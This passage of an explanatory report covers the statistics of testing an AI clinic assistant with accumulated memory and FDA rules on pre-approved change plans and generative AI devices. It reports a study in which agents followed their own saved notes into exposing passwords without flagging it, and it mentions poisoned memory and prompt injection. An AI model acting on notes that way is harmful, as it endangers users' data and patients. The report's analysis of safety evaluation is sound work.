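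The obvious remedy is to test the assistant with the kinds of memory it will have. *SafeCommit* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an agent with memory may safely act, distinguishes stale records, conflicting records, poisoned records (planted by an attacker) and records of permissions that have since changed. A clinic could add other classes, such as doctors' preferences, notes about other patients and summaries the assistant wrote. If there were ten classes of memory and the clinic's tools could be set up in twelve ways, there would be 120 combinations, or cells, to test.

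| What the assessor wants to show | Clean trials per cell | Trials in all 120 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Failure below 1%, with 95% confidence for each cell separately | 299 | 35,880 |
| Failure below 1%, with 95% confidence for all cells together | 775 | 93,000 |
| Failure below 0.1%, with 95% confidence for each cell separately | 2,995 | 359,400 |
| Failure below 0.1%, with 95% confidence for all cells together | 7,780 | 933,600 |

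The larger numbers allow for cells that pass by luck. If the assistant failed slightly more than 1% of the time in every cell, about six of the 120 cells would still produce 299 clean trials. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance for error among the 120 cells, so each cell has to meet a much stricter standard.

These trial counts also assume that the assistant never fails during testing. An assistant that fails once in a thousand trials is well within the 1% limit, but with 775 trials per cell it would fail at least once in about 65 of the 120 cells, and each of those cells would then need more trials. Without the correction, one failure raises the requirement from 299 trials to 473. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies in simulation, finds that the required number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

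Generating 93,000 answers is easy, but someone has to check whether each one is right. At two minutes each, this would take a clinician 3,100 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Automated judges are faster, but they make mistakes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to spot unsafe answers from office assistants, and it agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to detect large differences between systems, but hardly enough to confirm a failure rate below 1%.

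According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), most software failures involve only a few interacting parameters, so testers can often cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. With only two factors, this doesn't reduce the number of tests, because each of the 120 cells is itself a pair. But if the clinic also has three versions of the system prompt and five of the document store, there are 1,800 full combinations, and 120 well-chosen ones include every pair. The method is good at finding faults, but it doesn't bound the failure rate in untested combinations. It is also an open question whether language models with memory, like other software, fail mainly through simple interactions.

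*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a related measure that can at least reveal gaps, the share of combinations in one set of data that are missing from another. If the clinic's logs contain 60 combinations and the tests covered 45 of them, 15 are missing and the share is 0.25. Unlike the earlier 20%, which was a share of sessions, this measure counts each combination once, however often it occurs.

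### Why used states are hard to sample

An assessor would struggle to obtain the right memories even with an unlimited budget, because the clinic assistant writes many of its own notes. $P_{deploy}$ therefore depends partly on the system under test. An image classifier, by contrast, has no effect on the photographs used to test it. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) describes the same loop in machine maintenance, where a model's predictions lead engineers to service equipment, which changes the data the model receives next. The assessor also cannot simply reuse memories from an earlier version of the assistant, because a new version might have written different notes.

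Al-Tawaha and colleagues show that an agent's saved notes can make it unsafe even without an attacker. In one example, a developer asks an agent for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to do it. When the developer later asks for the check, the agent follows its own note and exposes passwords. The team put 20 such notes in agents' memories and surrounded them with increasing amounts of harmless, unrelated history. Exposures became more common with longer histories in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem.

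The same team simulated a medical office over about 4,000 interactions, far more than in the previous section's experiments. They saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the assistant store anything from the test. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the same model answered that request safely without memory. With memory designs that searched widely through old material, violation rates generally rose as history accumulated, reaching 30 to 50% in the synthetic settings. A design that kept only recent material stayed at roughly 10 to 20%. The researchers had picked requests likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

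Using the same requests each time mattered because a change in the requests can also change the number of violations. When the team ran an email agent on a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse. A clinic that compared its assistant's logs from month one and month six could easily mistake a change in its patients for a change in the assistant.

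Repeated trials on one memory also add less evidence than their number suggests. If a misleading note spoils one answer, it will probably spoil others, so the trials are not independent. Kaur applies a standard correction, the design effect:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If $\rho$ is 0.1, then 3,000 trials, made up of 25 messages put to each of 120 memories, give about as much information as 880 independent trials. If all 3,000 messages go to a single memory, they give about as much information about memories in general as ten independent trials. The formula is an approximation, and nobody knows the right $\rho$ for clinic notes, but an assessor clearly needs many memories as well as many messages.

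Copies of the product also diverge. If 400 clinics install the same approved assistant, six months later they will have 400 different memories. Suppose the notes at four clinics make the assistant fail 10% of the time, and it fails 0.1% of the time elsewhere. The average across all clinics is about 0.2%, which looks acceptable even though the failure rate at those four is far higher. An inspector who visited 30 clinics at random would miss all four about 73% of the time.

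### What a certificate could claim

A certificate might cover one snapshot of a system, its average behaviour across specified states, or its behaviour in every state within specified limits. Each type of certificate needs different evidence.

A snapshot claim covers a single recorded state of the assistant, and states that with exactly this memory, these tools and this prompt, it fails on less than 1% of requests of a stated kind. The assessor needs a complete recording of the state, representative requests and at least 299 trials without a failure, each starting from the same copy of the state. This is the easiest claim to establish and the quickest to go out of date. Strictly speaking, it no longer describes the clinic's assistant once the assistant saves its next note.

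An average claim covers a population of states, such as all clinics in their first six months of use. Supporting it requires a definition of that population and a random sample of actual states from it, with enough different clinics and memories to avoid the clustering problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions of use are part of the claim itself. Results for automated driving, for example, apply to the roads, weather and traffic in which the car operated, and extending them to other conditions requires more evidence. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise restricts its statistical guarantee to the distribution of tasks that the organisation declared in advance. An average claim can stay true when states change, as long as the population stays roughly the same, but it can also be true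 while a few clinics have a dangerous assistant.

Ordinary benchmark testing involves a similar difference between two claims. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample. Testing a system with a sample of memories adds uncertainty in the same way.

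An envelope claim covers every state within stated limits. An example is the claim that, whatever its notes contain, the assistant never sends a reply about chest pain until a nurse has approved it. Sampling cannot establish this because the envelope contains more possible memories than anyone could test, although a single counterexample would refute it. The assessor needs an argument that holds for every possible memory in the envelope, such as a proof about the software or a control outside the model that blocks the forbidden action (covered in a later section).

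The 120-cell calculation does not reach that standard. It supports only a claim about the average failure rate in each cell, and a cell with a rate below 1% may still contain memories with which the assistant fails every time. The provider's 3,000 fresh trials support only a claim about the assistant as tested, with an empty memory, but a clinic that buys the assistant will naturally read the certificate as a promise about its own future use.

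### Ordinary software has state too

One objection is that payroll systems, databases and aircraft controllers also have contents that change constantly, yet regulators approve them. If changing state made certification meaningless, hardly any software could have a valid certificate.

The reply is right about a lot of software, because engineers specify its state by listing the variables, the values each can take and the rules for changing them. A bank's database can reject any transaction that would take an account below zero, and this rule (an "invariant") holds whatever the other accounts contain. Testing a few balances also tells engineers about the rest, because the code treats them all the same way.

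A system's state can cause disasters even when it is specified. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, describes an air defence system whose timing error grew for as long as it stayed switched on. After one hour, the radar's search area was off by about 7 metres. After 20 hours, it was off by 137 metres, and the system could no longer track a Scud missile. In February 1991, a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours, and its search area was off by 687 metres. The battery failed to engage an incoming Scud, which killed 28 Americans. The designers had expected the system to run for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, Army officials had seen Israeli data showing the problem, but they assumed that other users did not run the system for so long.

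In a milder case, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already certified the Boeing 787 when laboratory testing showed that a counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If all four main units had started together, the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power at once, even in flight. The directive in the Federal Register (2015) ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this routine with corrected software.

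Both systems behaved well when fresh and became dangerous with use, as the clinic assistant might. But in those two systems, engineers could trace each failure to one number, calculate when that number would become dangerous, and reset it without losing anything of value. Restarting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds. Resetting the clinic assistant would mean wiping its memory, including the accurate notes that make it useful.

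The comparison breaks down where free text alters decisions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database can keep instructions and data apart, so that it never treats stored text as a command. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next token from all the text so far. The article is about attacks, but innocent notes work in the same way. The assistant's note about the Thursday heart clinic records a doctor's preference, but it can also act as a triage rule. An engineer has no permitted range to check the note against, and no formula links its wording to the assistant's next decision. Most such notes may well do no harm, but somebody has to test this, whereas with ordinary software engineers can often show it from the design.

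Much of the assistant is ordinary software, including its permission settings and approval steps, and assessors can treat those parts in the usual way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using repeated runs to check rules such as "never delete a file before backing it up". Those runs provide evidence only about the kinds of state they were run in. If separate code refuses every deletion until a backup exists, the rule holds whatever the agent remembers, provided that the code is correct and the agent cannot bypass it. Similar code could stop the clinic assistant from sending a reply without a nurse's approval, but it could not make the assistant recognise an urgent message, so assessors still need to test that ability with used memories.

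## How does medical device regulation approve software changes in advance?

Medical device regulators have long had to decide which changes to an approved product need a new review. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. The original assessment then extends to these future versions, provided that the manufacturer has said what it will change and how it will test the result.

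### The ordinary rule

A manufacturer with a device cleared through 510(k) must file a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use, according to the regulation quoted in FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The manufacturer cannot lawfully sell the changed device until FDA clears it. The rule is broader for high-risk devices with premarket approval: any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplementary application.

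The manufacturer applies the test itself. FDA offers a series of questions to guide the decision. If the manufacturer concludes that a change doesn't need a submission, it keeps a record of its reasoning, which an FDA investigator can ask to see.

| Question about the change | Likely result if the answer is yes | One of FDA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Document it | Encrypting a configuration file |
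| 2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Document it | Fixing code that cut specimen barcodes short at one invalid character |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New 510(k) | Adding a new measure of brain activity, which could be wrong and lead to a misdiagnosis |
| 3b. Does it add or alter a safeguard that is needed to prevent serious harm? | New 510(k) | Splitting an infusion pump's blockage alarm into upstream and downstream alarms |
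| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | Changing how an intensive care monitor detects dangerous heart rhythms |

If none of these questions settles whether a submission is needed, the manufacturer considers how much of the code it has rewritten. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a submission even if the claimed performance is the same.

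Because the rule covers changes that "could" have a significant effect, a manufacturer that expects such an effect must file even if its tests go well, and even if the effect is an improvement. If it expected no significant effect but the tests produce a surprise, it has to go through the questions again. It also can't always argue that a failure would be rare. Software failures tend to be systematic, so FDA considers traditional statistical methods unable to estimate their probability. Where nobody can estimate the overall probability of harm, the manufacturer should judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

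Two of FDA's examples show how fine the distinctions can be. Both concern a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree, and a manufacturer that wants fewer false stops. In the first, the manufacturer lets the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. It needs a new 510(k) because it has loosened a safeguard, even though it analysed the new distance and found it safe. In the second, the manufacturer improves the calculation of movement and keeps the original limit, so question 3b does not trigger a submission.

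Under question 3b, the clinic assistant's manufacturer would probably have to make a submission to remove the nurse's approval step if the assistant were a cleared device. A supplier's change may not require one. In another FDA example, the maker of a blood-oxygen sensor releases a new version, and the company whose monitor uses it has to update its software to recognise the new version number. The sensor's data specifications are the same, so the monitor probably doesn't need a new 510(k).

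Small changes can add up, so the manufacturer must compare each changed version with the device as FDA last cleared it, rather than with the previous release. It must file a new submission when the cumulative effect reaches the threshold, even if no single change would have reached it alone.

### The 2019 proposal

The ordinary rule works badly for machine learning. Retraining a model on new data often changes its performance, so a manufacturer that retrains every few months might have to file each time. For an algorithm that learns continuously, there might be no obvious time to file.

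FDA therefore suggested in its 2019 discussion paper that it could review a plan for future changes together with the original device, as it had already tried with several genetic sequencing tests. The plan's "pre-specifications" would describe what the manufacturer intended the algorithm to become, marking a "region of potential changes" around the original device. Its "algorithm change protocol" would describe how the manufacturer would collect data, retrain the algorithm, test it and release the update. A manufacturer that stayed within both could document a change and release it without further review. For changes beyond them, FDA might conduct a "focused review" of a revised plan.

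The proposal covered both locked and adaptive algorithms and allowed fairly broad changes, including better performance, new inputs (such as adding blood-oxygen data to a heart-rhythm detector) and some changes of intended use. In one hypothetical example, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Once its accuracy passed a threshold set in advance, it could also alert nurses directly, without a new review. FDA did set limits, so a plan for software that tracks the healing of scars could not turn it into a tool for diagnosing melanoma.

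FDA also expected manufacturers to report periodically on their updates and on how the devices performed in real use. It acknowledged that it might need new legal powers to implement the whole scheme.

### What Congress authorised

Congress created a legal basis for approving planned changes in advance on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to medical devices generally, including those without AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, FDA may clear a plan in a 510(k) if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device the manufacturer compares it with. The first condition stops a company from selling an inadequate device by promising to improve it later.

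Under the U.S. Code, competitors that use the device as a predicate may compare their products only with the version FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a new product could rely on a comparison with a version that FDA had never examined directly. If FDA later clears an updated version in a new 510(k), competitors may use that version as a predicate too.

The law lets FDA require labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. It leaves most of the detail to the agency.

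### The three parts of a plan

That detail is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the final guidance on these plans (PCCPs) for AI-enabled devices. It differs little from the 2023 draft, except that it covers all AI rather than only machine learning (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The version Brown and Szewczyk (2025) outline in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* still covers the contents of a plan, labelling, quality systems and the changes that need a new submission.

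A plan begins with a **description of modifications**. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test, so "improve the model over time" would be too vague. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from more scanner models, and improving performance for a group of patients that previously had too little data. The device must keep its intended use, and in general its "indications for use" (roughly, the conditions and patients it is for) should also stay the same. These limits are narrower than those in the 2019 proposal. The guidance reuses the feeding-tube software example, but the planned changes are now better detection and compatibility with more X-ray machines, and no longer include direct alerts to nurses.

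The description also has to state how each change will reach the device. A person takes part in making, reviewing or releasing a manual update, while software handles all of these steps in an automatic update, which FDA also calls continuous learning. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the changes these updates can make.

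Updates may be global, with every device in use getting the same change, or local, with a hospital or even a single patient getting a different version. The manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a local update. It also states how often it expects to update the devices, which may be once a year or continuously.

The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change. FDA divides it into four areas:

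- *Data management* covers where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients who will use the device, and how experts will determine the right answers. The manufacturer has to keep test data away from the people developing the model. If it plans to use the same test set repeatedly, it should explain how it will stop developers from gradually learning what is in it.
- *Retraining* covers which parts of the software may change and what will prompt the work. The prompt might be a certain quantity of new data, a fixed date or a shift in the data the device receives.
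- *Performance evaluation* covers the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the latest version, which makes it harder for a series of small losses to go unnoticed.
- *Update procedures* cover how the new version will reach users, what they will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it afterwards. FDA's suggested questions include whether users can decline an update and when the manufacturer would return devices to an earlier version.

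The plan must also show which methods apply to which change. FDA suggests a table with a row for each change and a column for each of the four areas, so that a reviewer can check that nothing lacks a test.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the original device with a version that includes each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. Changes that are harmless alone may interact badly. For example, retraining a model to raise fewer false alarms and letting it accept a noisier sensor might together make it miss more emergencies than either change would alone. The assessment must also cover effects on the rest of the device, including its hardware.

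### One of FDA's scenarios, with numbers

The guidance describes six hypothetical devices. One is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data. To pass, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

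FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on $n$ recorded episodes. Let $b$ be the number that only the original detects and $c$ the number that only the new version detects. The estimated change in sensitivity and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

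A common way to apply the margin is to require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, $d - 1.96\,SE$, to be above $-0.03$.

Suppose the original detects 900 of 1,000 episodes and the new version detects 895, with $b = 25$ and $c = 20$. Sensitivity has fallen by half a point, and the lower limit is a fall of about 1.8 points, so the new version passes. With 200 episodes and the same proportions ($b = 5$, $c = 4$), the estimated fall is still half a point, but the lower limit is a fall of about 3.4 points, so the new version fails. It may be just as good, but the manufacturer has too little evidence to show it. A plan therefore needs to fix the pass mark and either the sample size or the method for choosing it.

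If the new version also raises significantly fewer false alarms, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and documents the change. It doesn't need to send FDA a new submission.

In a second version of the scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which might be more valuable than the improvement it had planned. But it needs a new submission to do so, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions about a patient's future state.

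### Failed tests and changes outside the plan

If a version misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and leave the change out. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a corrupted data file. This exception is reasonable but needs scrutiny, because an inadequate model will eventually pass if a company finds enough reasons to repeat the test.

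A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rule. It may be minor and need only documentation, but often it isn't. In an example from the guidance, the maker of the feeding-tube software uses the same image database to train a function that detects a collapsed lung. The new function performs exactly as well as the old one but still needs a new submission because it does something FDA has not reviewed.

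A manufacturer must follow the plan's methods as well as stay within its list of changes. In another of FDA's scenarios, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the manufacturer to tune it at particular sites for patients with a certain condition. The manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the way of deciding what the right answer was), so this change needs a new submission too.

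The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and FDA could seize the device or seek an injunction. A manufacturer does not have to use its plan and can always file a new submission instead.

### Keeping track of versions

FDA's letter authorising the device includes the plan's title and version number. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new submission, because the plan would not constrain a company that could revise its own pass marks. If FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan during the review, FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

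Later submissions must summarise the changes the manufacturer has already made. FDA uses the summary to understand the current device, but does not intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate. Confidence in the changes therefore depends largely on the quality of the original plan and the manufacturer's records.

The labelling should state that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. When the manufacturer makes a change, it adds to the labelling a description of the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, including any differences between sites. The labelling should not describe a planned change as though it were already in the product, because that could mislead users. A new version or model of a device that carries a unique identifier needs a new identifier.

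A hospital investigating a wrong result could then find out which version produced it, what tests that version had passed and what had changed since the previous version. This works for a model that changes only through releases, but a version number would not show what was in the clinic assistant's notes.

Japan has had a comparable scheme, IDATEN, since 2020. Once the authorities have confirmed a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer notifies them of each change that fits the plan instead of applying for a new approval. FDA, by contrast, relies mainly on the manufacturer's own records until the next submission or inspection.

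### How much manufacturers use the plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use a plan under the American scheme. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports this as a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

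Timing may explain some of the low uptake. The study period began just after Congress passed the law, and FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so many manufacturers had to design their products with only draft guidance. Companies that don't expect to change their models also don't need a plan. But the scheme's requirements probably deter some companies that would benefit. Before the first sale, they must know what they will want to change, how they will test it and what result will be good enough. Any change they fail to foresee falls under the ordinary rule.

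Adaptive devices prompted much of the 2019 proposal, but in November 2024 Jessica Paulsen, FDA's associate director for digital health, said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device, Healthcare Dive reported. It is unclear whether this is still true. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions no such device but doesn't address the question directly. Until at least late 2024, then, FDA's experience with these plans came from devices that stayed locked between updates, so it offers little evidence on whether a plan can control a device that keeps changing while in use.

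### Does the plan cover the right thing?

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Science* in 2019, soon after the proposal. They argued that regulators should put less effort into planning for future changes to an algorithm and more into continuous monitoring and managing risk. They developed the point in *The need for a system view* (2020), which FDA cites in its guidance, arguing that regulators should assess the whole system in which a product operates, including its users and the organisation around them.

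Suppose two hospitals install the same version of the intensive care alarm. In one, a nurse reaches the bedside within a minute of each alarm. In the other, staff hear so many alarms from other equipment that they often ignore this one. The software has the same sensitivity in both places, and an update could pass every test in the plan, yet patients in the second hospital would get much less benefit. Results could also get worse with no change in the software, for example if a ward loses experienced staff. A plan that starts from changes to the product gives the manufacturer no reason to look for either problem.

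FDA officials have accepted much of the argument. Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf (2025), in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, say it is increasingly evident that AI performance needs monitoring in the environment where people use it. Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, quoted this view when presenting the plans and listed monitoring after release as a separate part of FDA's approach. The guidance also takes some account of users, since manufacturers should consider whether tests on stored data are enough or whether clinicians need to try the changed device. Manufacturers should also have a strategy for responding if the device performs unexpectedly badly in real use.

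Monitoring is a good but partial answer, because it finds a problem only after patients have been exposed to it. FDA also has authority mainly over manufacturers, which can't decide how many nurses a hospital employs or how quickly they respond. A full "system view" would mean assessing hospitals as well as products, which would be a very different job from the one FDA does now.

It is also unclear whether FDA has the powers to oversee even the product properly after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office recommended in 2024 that FDA identify the changes in law it needs to oversee AI devices. In September 2025, FDA asked the public how best to measure the devices' performance in real use. Congress has since ordered the agency to report on whether it needs further powers to monitor performance and patient safety after deployment.

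## Does advance approval of changes work for generative and agentic medical devices?

The change plans in the previous section suit a model that its manufacturer retrains, tests and then releases. Devices built on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, fit that pattern less well. Such a device may accept almost any question and may answer the same question differently each time.

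On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA left open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches described there.

FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports, for example, that the agency considers advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy low risk and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain high risk, although both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive. FDA would expect more evidence for higher-risk functions.

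By this measure, the clinic assistant became riskier when the clinic connected it to the booking tool and let it send routine replies without a nurse. Both changes came after any premarket review.

### Assessment before marketing

FDA compares its proposed assessment to the training of doctors. Nobody can test a doctor on every case they will meet, so examiners test core abilities and then watch the doctor practise. The first stage for a device would be benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs large sets of test cases through it without involving patients.

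According to Innolitics, the paper lists ten elements to test, and which ones are used for a device would depend on its intended use and risk. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope and admitting uncertainty. Four cover clinical skills such as knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and communicating. Two cover whether results stay consistent across patient groups and when testers repeat a case, reword it or place it in a long conversation. The tenth is for agents. Too much caution counts as an error, as does too little, so a device would fail if it sent every patient to the emergency department or refused reasonable questions.

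The manufacturer would fix the test methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. Whoever judges the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the company that built the underlying model. FDA would apply the same rule to a language model acting as the judge.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether the device performs as well in realistic conditions. FDA describes five methods, and a low-risk device might need only one of the first few:

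- running the device on past inputs from real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but its outputs do not affect care
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgements of the device's answers in real cases
- a prospective clinical study

Many messages have no single right answer, so the standard of comparison might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician.

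Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. She adds that pass marks should follow from a device's design requirements, but that FDA's paper does not discuss how a manufacturer should write requirements for a device whose outputs vary and may keep changing.

FDA wants manufacturers to test the finished device "as configured and intended to be deployed", rather than the foundation model alone. The test would then include the clinic assistant's prompt, tools and filters. The phrase is less clear about memory, because the assistant is configured with an empty memory but intended to work with a full one. Shadow deployment would help a little, since the assistant could collect notes from real messages. But it would miss notes from staff corrections, because staff would not be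 using the assistant's replies. A clinical study lasting several months would produce more realistic memories, at much greater cost.

### The first assessment as a baseline

The premarket results would also serve as a baseline. After changing the model, prompt, retrieval method or filters, the manufacturer could rerun the benchmarks and compare the scores. Suppose the assistant recognised 970 of 1,000 emergency messages before authorisation, but only 930 after the manufacturer rewrote the prompt to shorten its replies. The manufacturer would then have good reason to withdraw the new prompt.

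The comparison covers only what the manufacturer loads into the test copy. A useful baseline for this assistant would therefore include several sets of stored notes from the start, so the manufacturer could later test the same messages with the same notes.

FDA mentions that questions from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data. A newer model might then score better because it was trained on the answers, and a manufacturer could mistake this for an improvement in the device. Private test cases reduce the risk, but only if the model's developer never sees them.

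### More monitoring, less evidence at the start

FDA describes three ways to monitor a device after it reaches the market. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real inputs and outputs, or check the device for drift. Digital Health Insights attributes drift to changes in patient populations, data environments or the components of the underlying model. The clinic assistant's notes would be another cause, unless "data environments" includes them.

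For a device with memory, the three methods miss different problems. Repeated benchmarks have known answers, so a fall in the score is easy to interpret, but they detect the effect of memory only if the manufacturer tests copies of the memories that clinics have. Reviewing real outputs does capture that effect, but clinicians who reviewed 1,000 outputs a month from 400 clinics would see only two or three from each. They would also need to see the notes behind each answer. Without them, the chest pain patient's Thursday appointment might look like an ordinary misjudgement, and nobody would find the note about reflux that caused it.

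Drift monitoring could cover every clinic with little effort, for instance by tracking the share of messages that the assistant classes as urgent. But a fall in that share might result from a sensible instruction from a doctor, so someone would still have to investigate. FDA also asks whether other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, and recognises that they would need testing too.

FDA then asks whether good monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a premarket study covers only one model version and one group of patients, both fixed months before launch, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, so it has a commercial interest, but its argument applies especially to a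 device whose later memories do not exist at the time of the study.

Lenz is more sceptical. FDA has said in guidance on weighing benefits and risks that data collected after marketing can fill gaps in the original evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

Accepting a lighter initial review in exchange for later monitoring seems easier to justify when a nurse checks the assistant's drafts than when the assistant sends them itself. The nurse has a chance to catch failures that monitoring has not yet found. A lighter initial review would be hard to defend if the clinic could remove the nurse a month later.

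### When the vendor changes the model

Many device makers will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and often hosts. When the vendor hosts the model, the device sends text to the vendor's servers and receives an answer. If the vendor replaces the model behind the same web address, the device changes that day, perhaps without its manufacturer knowing. Under the ordinary rule, a manufacturer decides whether a change needs a submission before it sells the changed device, but here the device changes before the manufacturer has made that decision.

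Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of responses that FDA is considering, from having the manufacturer document the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation is possible only if the vendor lets the manufacturer postpone the update.

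FDA asks which contractual and technical measures would help manufacturers detect and respond to vendors' updates. Hall Render suggests that companies consider notice of updates, version control, audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. Innolitics recommends "version pinning", in which the device keeps using one named version of the model until the manufacturer switches to another. This is probably the most valuable measure because it lets the manufacturer decide when the model changes. Pinning is temporary, since vendors retire old versions, so the contract would need to keep the old version running long enough for the manufacturer to repeat its tests and, if necessary, get a decision from FDA.

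Innolitics proposed in 2024 that device makers rerun a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. This limits how long a large change can go unnoticed, but patients will already have used the changed device by the time the test fails. Katten, a law firm, notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own.

A new model may also react differently to notes that are already in memory. Jain and colleagues found that models differ widely in how they respond to the same kind of user profile. After an update, notes that did no harm for months could therefore start to distort the assistant's answers, or notes that had been distorting them could stop doing so. A manufacturer that benchmarked the new model with an empty memory would miss both effects.

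It is unclear whether a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover a vendor's update to its model. Hall Render sees a tension, because a plan has to describe changes in advance and generative systems may change in ways that are hard to specify. A manufacturer that retrains its own model knows what data it will add and what it hopes to improve, but a vendor's new version might alter anything from medical knowledge to how often the model refuses requests, for reasons the vendor keeps confidential. Innolitics is more optimistic about the plans and compares them to "test-driven development" with tests that FDA has approved beforehand. On that view, FDA would need to know less about how the new model was built, provided the model passed the tests.

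A plan to "adopt whatever the vendor releases next" would probably be too vague under the 2024 guidance, but a narrower plan might work. It could allow only new versions from one vendor, with a fixed period of notice, and require each version to pass every benchmark, not only those the vendor expected to improve. Such an update is still a discrete change with a date, so the manufacturer can test it before it reaches patients.

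### Master files for foundation models

Device makers often cannot tell FDA much about a vendor's model because the vendor has not shared the details with them. FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", which the vendor would submit to the agency in confidence. With the vendor's permission, any device maker using the model could refer to the file in its own submission without seeing it.

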